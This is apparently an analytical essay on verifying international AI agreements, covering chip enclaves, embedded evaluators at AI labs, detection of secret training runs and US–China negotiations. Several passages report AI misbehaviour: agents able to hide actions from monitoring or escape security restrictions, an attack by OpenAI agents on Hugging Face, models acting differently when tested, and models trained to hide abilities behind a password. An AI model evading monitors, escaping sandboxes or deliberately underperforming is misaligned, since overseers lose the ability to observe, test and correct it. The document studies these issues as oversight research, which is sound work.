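AI testers can't check their hardware by taking it apart. Researchers at Princeton used the 6502, a processor from 1975, in an information barrier because its designers had no reason to rig it and, with only a few thousand transistors, it was simple enough for inspectors to examine. The H100, an AI chip, has 80 billion transistors. The most testers can do is buy their chips from ordinary stock, which makes it harder to plant a rigged one but doesn't help if the maker has put the same weakness in all of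 them.

Princeton researchers also proposed a way to test warheads in 2014 that doesn't use a computer, which could be rigged. The owner secretly preloads each detector so that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total, such as 1,000 counts. Where a warhead would add 300 counts, the owner preloads 700. A real warhead would therefore produce a blank image, while a fake would produce a pattern. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the object being tested and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real, so an owner who had prepared special detectors for a fake would be caught half the time.

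Governments have demonstrated information barriers, including in a joint project between Britain and Norway, but no disarmament treaty has yet relied on one to verify warheads. Engineers solved much of the technical problem, but inspections also depended on governments wanting them.

### Working inside the developer's offices

Testers who visit a developer can read code, talk to staff and follow up anything odd, which nobody can do inside an enclave. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a visit to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what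 OpenAI had removed from it.

These arrangements protect the owner much better than the tester. The developer could read any questions a visitor types into its computer, so a visit is a poor way to use secret ones. For classified questions, the US government instead brought Anthropic's model into its own top-secret environment.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company for longer periods. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak to staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

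Within weeks the companies and the evaluators were arguing over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

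The companies also worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A joint body examining six developers at once would then need six separate teams, and few people are qualified.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

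OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of later models | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | How models change during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |
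| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest which employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

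Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its researchers will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

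In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He is right that they fall short, at least so far. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will show whether the first terms were a cautious start or the most OpenAI will accept.

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A treaty could protect staff who speak to a joint body's inspectors and let the inspectors choose whom to interview.

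### How much do testers miss through a chat window?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could use the model only through an interface, and failed. Only one team had this restricted access, which is a small sample, and the experiment doesn't show whether the other teams succeeded because of the weights or the data.

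During the July visit to OpenAI, METR and Redwood discovered a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security restrictions. A customer could hardly have seen either. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Testers who get more access may still not see everything. When the same two organisations investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at the company. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

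These cases show that deeper access can uncover important problems, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the problems that testers limited to the interface have missed in models no one examined more closely.

### What a verified score leaves open

An enclave can run a test correctly even if the test itself is bad. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings in which testers obtained them. Secrecy makes bad tests harder to notice, because outside experts can't criticise questions they can't see. A joint body could ask experts from several members to review its questions, but then more people might leak them.

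The company might also submit one model for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing each result in a public log with the hash of the tested model. The company would serve its customers from an enclave that loads only weights with that hash, and each reply would come with an attestation linking it to the test.

In their own experiment, the basic enclave could hold only the compressed model, so their protocol lets a company test that version, deploy the full one, and prove that the first was made from the second. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full model scored 58.9%, so a company could pass a safety test with a weaker model than the one it sells.

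A hash of the weights also leaves out the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model, which can greatly change its behaviour. The parties could hash those too, but then after any small update the hash would no longer match the tested version. A joint body would need a rule about which changes require a new test.

Checkers could instead record some of the deployed model's replies and recompute them with the tested weights. The same weights don't always produce identical replies, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The AViD summary mentions a prototype that overcomes this, and says current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Anthropic has committed to building its own prototype. If only the developer's staff use a model, however, no outside customer can check its replies.

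Companies can also choose which result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite one that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 equally good versions each took a 1,000-question test and typically got half the answers right, the luckiest would score about three percentage points above the average. An enclave would truthfully attest to that score, so to reveal the selection, the log would have to record every test before anyone knew the result.

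Finally, a model may be able to do more than it does in the test, because it might refuse, lack the right tools or deliberately underperform. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, and keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent that. Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often restores the ability. The institute with the 1,000 questions about poisons would therefore learn more if the company let it fine-tune the model inside the enclave first.

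## Could members detect a secret AI project or a broken agreement?

A government could let outside testers examine every model it admits to having while secretly training another. If the members of a joint body agree not to train models above a set limit elsewhere, they need a way to detect violations. They also need to know that the body's own chips do only the agreed work, because whoever runs the data centre could use them for something else.

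The second check is probably easier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared goal, because international institutions normally tell their members enough to show that nobody is misusing the resources. They think states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside one another's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. An exclusive project, whose members give up training large models at home, therefore needs much more verification than a laboratory that works alongside other developers.

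Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job into four questions:

1. Did the declared models and their outputs come about in the way the owner claims?
2. Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
3. Do the declared uses account for everything the known data centres have done?
4. Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over small sites?

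Inspectors can investigate the first three questions at known sites, but they have to work out where to look before they can investigate the fourth.

How easily members could detect a forbidden project depends heavily on its size. If the limit were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, a government would need about 145,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach it in 100 days. Each chip can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, but perhaps 4 × 10^14 of them are useful in a real training run, which gives about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations per chip over 100 days.

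### Checking a training run afterwards

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that later proposals still draw on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It would work like this:

1. Governments keep track of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factory.
2. At random moments, each chip pauses briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip records a hash of it.
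3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that it came from. Inspectors check that this training would really have produced those weights.

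The copies have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load a fake model just before each copy. Inventing a false transcript should also be hard, because the weights depend on the exact data and settings. The developer would need a different, innocent training history that produced the same weights. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could find one, but leaves this as an open problem.

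Inspectors wouldn't have to check many chips to catch a big run. Suppose a country has a million chips, and 145,000 of them have spent the past month on a run that is already over the limit. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those 145,000 chips will hold evidence by the end of the month. Each chip the inspectors pick at random then has a nearly 14% chance of exposing the run, and checking 16 chips gives them a 90% chance of catching it. If the run used only 16,000 chips, they would need to check about 150.

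Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million AI chips, which would raise his estimate to about 460 inspectors if nothing else changed, still a small number for a global agency.

Checking the transcripts takes more computing. Repeating a whole training run would take as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer faked 50 of them, repeating 45 at random gives a 90% chance of finding a fake. But if a developer can hide the forbidden work in a single segment, inspectors would have to repeat 900 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such partial checks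 is an unsolved problem.

The scheme's guarantee would also cover only the chips that the owner let inspectors monitor, a gap that better mathematics won't close. AI chips can do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell this apart from training. He would therefore exempt some chips for the time being, and a government could use those for forbidden training. Many older chips also lack the security features that the scheme needs.

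### Watching a data centre from outside the chips

New security features could make chips easier to check, but Harack and colleagues expect them to take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. A rival government would also struggle to trust these features, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The researchers see more promise in separate monitors that attach to existing equipment.

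A network tap records the data passing between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 proposal, would place the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of how a cluster was used, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to compare the record with what the operator declared, for instance by repeating some of the declared work and checking that it produced the same data.

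Another kind of monitor measures power. If the data centre uses more electricity than the declared work should need, the chips may be doing something else. At about one kilowatt per chip, our 145,000 chips draw 145 megawatts. If the meters and the predictions together are accurate to 1%, about 1,450 chips could do secret work without anyone noticing. In 100 days those chips could supply only a hundredth of the training limit, so the power meters could rule out a large secret training run.

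They would be much worse at ruling out secret use of a finished model. A model with about a trillion parameters fits on roughly 14 H100s, so those 1,450 chips could run about 100 copies. The host's armed forces might find 100 copies very useful. This is a reason to doubt that a joint laboratory's ordinary reports to its members would be enough, although Harack and colleagues' optimism about pooled resources suggests they would be.

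Members could also get information from people. Three of the six "layers" of verification in Baker and colleagues' proposal are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors for things like power. Baker and colleagues want the layers to be largely independent, so that a government that evaded one would still have to evade the rest. The human layers need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

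A secret project is far more likely to be exposed if 500 people know about it than if 50 do. The risk of leaks that seemed to be a weakness of a joint laboratory therefore helps inspectors here. A government can make leaks less likely, however, by imprisoning whistleblowers.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Miss small sites |
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Need many people and can't watch continuously |
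| Live video tours | Usable now | Show where chips are, but not what they compute |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Usable now | Depend on who is willing to talk |
| Sealed enclaves in AI chips | On sale for commercial use | May not withstand the strongest states |
| Network taps and partial recomputation | Small prototypes | Untested in a large data centre |
| Power sensors matched to declared work | Under development | Could miss small secret jobs |
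| A register of every new chip | Proposal | Leaves out chips already sold |
| Random copies of the weights | Proposal | Many older chips can't make them securely |
| A neutral data centre for sensitive checks | Proposal | Would hold several countries' secrets |

In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought that separate monitors might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install. By mid-2026 the work consisted of small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its own system of network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo builds this kind of technology and is promoting its field, so the attackers' published results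 will be better evidence than its article.

Export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are, such as a video tour in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. The same methods could later help monitor an AI agreement, though they would only detect violations, not stop them.

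### How small could a secret project become?

If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability threefold a year, roughly their estimated pace between 2012 and 2023, it falls ninefold in two years. The government that needed 145,000 chips at first would then need about 16,000:

| Years later | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145 megawatts |
| 2 | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
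| 3 | 5,400 | 5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2 megawatts |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each detection method works as sites get smaller. It finds that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

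A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. In the study behind the 10-megawatt figure, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

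Two years into the example, the secret project is still just large enough to see from space if the government doesn't try to hide it, but it probably would try. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The government could also train for a year instead of 100 days, which would require about 4,400 chips, or spread 16,000 chips over ten sites of 1.6 megawatts each. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals don't depend on such training being impractical.

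Electricity records wouldn't reliably reveal a secret data centre. A power company would notice a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. An unfriendly government could also refuse to hand over the records.

The other approach is to count chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located data centres containing just 15% of the total, but it was looking only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the untraced chips could be traced with more work, which would leave something like a million with no known owner. The first secret run would need about a seventh of those million chips,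 and the run two years later would need less than 2%.

A register of new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, and it should be feasible because so few firms can make them. The hidden chips would also wear out within several years. But in this example the number of chips a cheat needs falls by two-thirds every year, so the stock would probably stay large enough for a secret project for some time.

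The members would also have to keep lowering the legal limit on training compute, and with each cut inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. The strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, as does the 2023 plan for a single AGI laboratory. A 100-day training run of that size needs about 290 chips, which would fit in three containers.

Shavit's partial answer is that the most worrying models may be those at the frontier, which will probably still need many chips. This is reassuring if members mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, but abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands get easier to develop in secret every year.

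### What could an IAEA for AI count?

In September 2026, Norway and Finland proposed that UN members work towards an international institution that could set standards for AI and help verify them. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

Belfield describes how such an agency might develop. The existing AI safety institutes would jointly run the first tests of frontier models, and governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries kept to the safeguards and, finally, try out inspections of data centres.

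The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing, measuring and sampling. They look hardest for amounts that could be enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other methods the IAEA combines with bookkeeping, including remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental sampling. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth and can find particles from work that finished long ago.

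The agency's standard agreement also requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets that its inspectors see. A country can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its premises so that the documents never leave, and it can object to particular inspectors. During some visits, the country may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as they can still find out what they came to check.

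Some nuclear inspection methods would carry over to AI quite well. Inspectors can count chips, and the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

The comparison is weaker once the chips are in place, because computing leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that arms inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful results in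 advance. A power meter provides a physical measurement, but the same chips can draw much the same power whether they are training a medical model or a cyber weapon.

For AI, the amount that matters also keeps changing. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. An AI agency would have to keep revising its figure, and its members would have to agree each time.

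Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb elsewhere. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors ask for quick access to places a country hasn't declared. The protocol is voluntary, and Benin Web TV's *Nucléaire saoudien* reports that in September 2026 Saudi Arabia was preparing to accept some similar powers without adopting the whole protocol. An AI agency that could visit only declared data centres would have the same weakness the IAEA had in Iraq.

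### Would the inspectors learn too much?

A government might object that an inspector who can tell what its chips are doing can also learn its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and treat it as the central political problem for some AI agreements. The objection is strongest for the armed forces, because even a monitor that leaked nothing else would reveal a data centre's location to a rival, which is useful in a war.

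In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that inspection by software can be safer than inspection by a person, because people remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program and confirm that it keeps and sends only what they agreed. The enclave tests that Anthropic and Google took part in rely on the same idea. But Harack accepts that today's enclaves were built for commercial use and that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

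For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues suggest building the monitors jointly. A network tap or a power sensor doesn't need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could make the parts together in an older factory while watching each other. They could also examine finished monitors, much as warhead inspectors pick one of several identical machines to take apart.

The monitors would record only hashes of the data that passed through them. If the other side wanted to check something, the owner would bring the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. The hashes would prove it was the same data. The other side's tests, which could also be secret, would run in the centre, and only the verdict would leave it.

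This is a good answer to the fear of rigged monitors. It is less convincing about the neutral data centre, which would at times hold the most valuable models and data of several rival powers. The centre would need something like RAND's highest security level, which no laboratory has reached. One successful break-in could reveal more than years of routine checks, each of which would reveal very little. The members could limit the damage by bringing in only small pieces of a model at a time and erasing them afterwards.

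Data centres in sealed containers may also reduce the military problem. Inspectors would examine each container once, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret place. Harack and colleagues propose research into this idea. They also advise governments to start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that future inspections would reveal less.

Baker and colleagues worry that the people running the verification system could abuse it. A system that can switch chips off could also be used as a weapon, so they would require several parties to approve any shutdown. They would exempt small-scale computing, partly to keep verification from extending to all computing.

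### What happens after somebody cheats?

The first alarm will often be false. Suppose monitors check 1,000 large data centres every month and raise a false alarm in 1% of checks. The members would get ten false alarms a month, and they could hardly treat each one as a breach of the treaty. They would need steps between an alarm and an accusation, such as a request for an explanation and then a visit at short notice. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do. Without that rule, a member could hide a violation by keeping the inspectors out.

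The investigation would have to be quick. Shavit's example aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, but by then the developer may have copied the weights to places where inspectors will never find them. He points out that inspectors could set their alarm below the limit. If it went off at a fifth of the limit, our 100-day run would trigger it after 20 days, leaving at most 80 days to respond. Developers would then have to declare legal runs above the alarm level in advance so that inspectors wouldn't investigate those too.

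If the chips are in a monitored building, someone can cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. This doesn't work at a hidden site, so the most effective penalty would apply mainly to countries that had let monitors in. A government that hid its chips would face slower penalties. The members could stop selling it new chips or suspend its access to the joint model, but it would keep the chips it had and the model it had trained. They could also drop the limit for everyone, but that would restart the race with the cheating country ahead.

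In Iran, inspectors measured the stockpile of enriched uranium well, but a military response left them knowing less about it. The IAEA calculated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the 3.67% allowed by a 2015 agreement that has since collapsed. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Arab News' *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral* reports that, more than a year later, the IAEA still had no access to the key sites and nobody could say for certain what had happened to the uranium. In September 2026 four Western governments drafted a resolution to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations.

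Bombing would be an even less reliable way to stop a secret AI project. It could destroy a data centre and delay the next training run, but a copy of the finished model might already be in another country.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, don't yet have a limit to enforce. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of their November 2026 talks as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good testing practice, keeping human judgment in control and creating a channel for reporting serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Inspectors would therefore have no text to check either country's conduct against.

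A treaty could make penalties harder to block by making them automatic. Under Forethought's draft, the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The members could instead agree that chip deliveries to a country stop when inspectors report a breach, and restart only if most other members vote to resume them. Similarly, a World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But in 2019 the United States disabled the organisation's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new judges, and since then a government that loses a case has been able to stall the ruling by filing an appeal that the body can't hear.

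## Would governments and companies join?

A treaty's penalties matter only if the countries with the best AI sign it. Each government and company will compare what it could get from a joint body with what it could get alone.

### The leader's choice

The United States has the strongest models, so it would give up the most. Other members would receive some of the benefits and could delay its decisions. In return, they would share the cost, and a joint project might end a race in which somebody builds something disastrous.

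A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the size of the lead. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points in total, and a disaster would cost the leader 200:

| | Going alone | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the benefit after success | 80 points | 50 points |
| Cost | 10 points | 6 points |
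| Risk of disaster | 10% | 5% |
| Score | 34 | 29 |

The score is the chance of success times the share, minus the cost, minus the risk of disaster times 200. Going alone gives 0.8 × 80 − 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 34, so the leader stays out. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the answer:

| Change | Going alone | Joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 29 | Alone |
| The lead shrinks, and the chance of success alone falls to 60% | 18 | 29 | Join |
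| Both risks of disaster double | 14 | 19 | Join |
| The joint project is as risky as going alone | 34 | 19 | Alone |

The leader should join once its chance of winning alone drops below about 74%, or once both risks are more than 1.5 times as large. But this assumes that joining halves the risk. A joint laboratory that did not end the existing race might not reduce the risk, and then the leader would have little reason to join.

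The calculation also keeps the leader's share at 50 points, although a leader that waited until its lead shrank would probably get worse terms. The United States, for example, had its strongest position in Intelsat at the start.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely by distilling their models and copying their proven methods. The article concludes that the United States could slow down by itself without losing its lead. If following closely saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

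This is a serious argument against joining, because the leader would get some extra safety without sharing anything. But it is weaker than it looks because, as ChinaTalk accepts, holding back releases doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, so the companies would still be racing one another in private. Limits on their computing power would slow development itself, but would also reduce the lead somewhat.

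### The rival's choice

China seems to have much more reason to join. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning alone, and every other number for going alone is the same as for the United States. It would then score −14 by going alone, and 11 if it joined and received 30 points of the benefit.

But if China puts its chance of catching up at 50%, going alone would score 10, almost as much as joining. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

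If the United States believes it has an 80% chance and China believes it has a 50% chance, at least one of them is wrong. The United States would need about 56 points of the benefit to prefer joining, and China would need about 29. That totals about 85, but in this example they have only 80 to divide because the other members get 20. The talks would fail because both sides are confident, even though one of them would be better off accepting less than it demands.

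Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the US government to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to make a mutual slowdown more attractive. Such a threat reduces what China can expect to gain from going alone.

The threat may also become less effective the more it is used. On 16 November 2026, three days before the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that week that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to make its own. He thought China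 was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, the United States will have this bargaining power for some time.

### Allies, middle powers and countries without AI companies

The best argument for American allies to join is that they lost access to Anthropic's newest models overnight in June 2026. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among thinkers on AI outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. Few of these countries could afford to build a leading model alone, but by pooling their money they could at least bargain together.

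Allies also have reason to doubt American promises. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the US government lifted June's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who consider governing by negotiation less transparent and less stable than passing laws. An ally that joined an American-led project would therefore want its access written into the treaty rather than left to an informal understanding.

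Joining a body without the United States has a different drawback. Its members would have to persuade American companies to let them test models, or spend years trying to build comparable ones.

Countries without AI companies can offer a joint body customers, votes at the United Nations and sometimes cheap electricity, but not much technology. If a joint project made a disaster less likely, they would be safer whether or not they belonged to it, so safety alone gives them little reason to pay. They need access, money or training in return for following the rules. Forethought proposes setting aside 10% of the profits for countries in good standing to provide this incentive. China's free models compete with such an offer, because anyone can download them without joining.

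India is somewhere between these groups. It is one of the largest users of AI, but has trouble getting access to the most powerful models, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). In March 2024, its government began a programme worth 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion) to build up computing capacity, data and skills. India supports international collaboration, but would rather have flexible rules that countries can adapt than strict ones that apply everywhere.

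### What the United States and China have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

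Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, soon wrote that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the US and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would involve much less than joint evaluation, because American testers could explain how they look for dangerous abilities without seeing a Chinese model or showing anyone an American one.

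Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that their understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions also meant that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. China's state news agency was less specific, reporting that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

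Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's reported remarks after the meeting covered military AI, chips and trade, but not the exchange of testing practice or the incident channel. He said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

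Trump also told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow it. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official had already said on 1 September that the United States would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. The G20's leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

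The United States therefore seems willing to accept warnings and exchanges of information, but not a foreign vote on what American companies build. This rules out nearly every joint development body in which other countries would have real power. The United States might accept a body that it controlled, but China would be unlikely to join.

### China's organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

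The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of these aims commits members to building or testing a model together. Xinhua's announcement gave no budget, voting rules or start date. So far there is only a signed agreement to create the organisation, though that is more than supporters of a CERN for AI have achieved.

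Xi made a more technical offer to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, at its 2026 summit in New Delhi, where he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. In July he had said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran describes the proposal as an alternative to costly Western systems.

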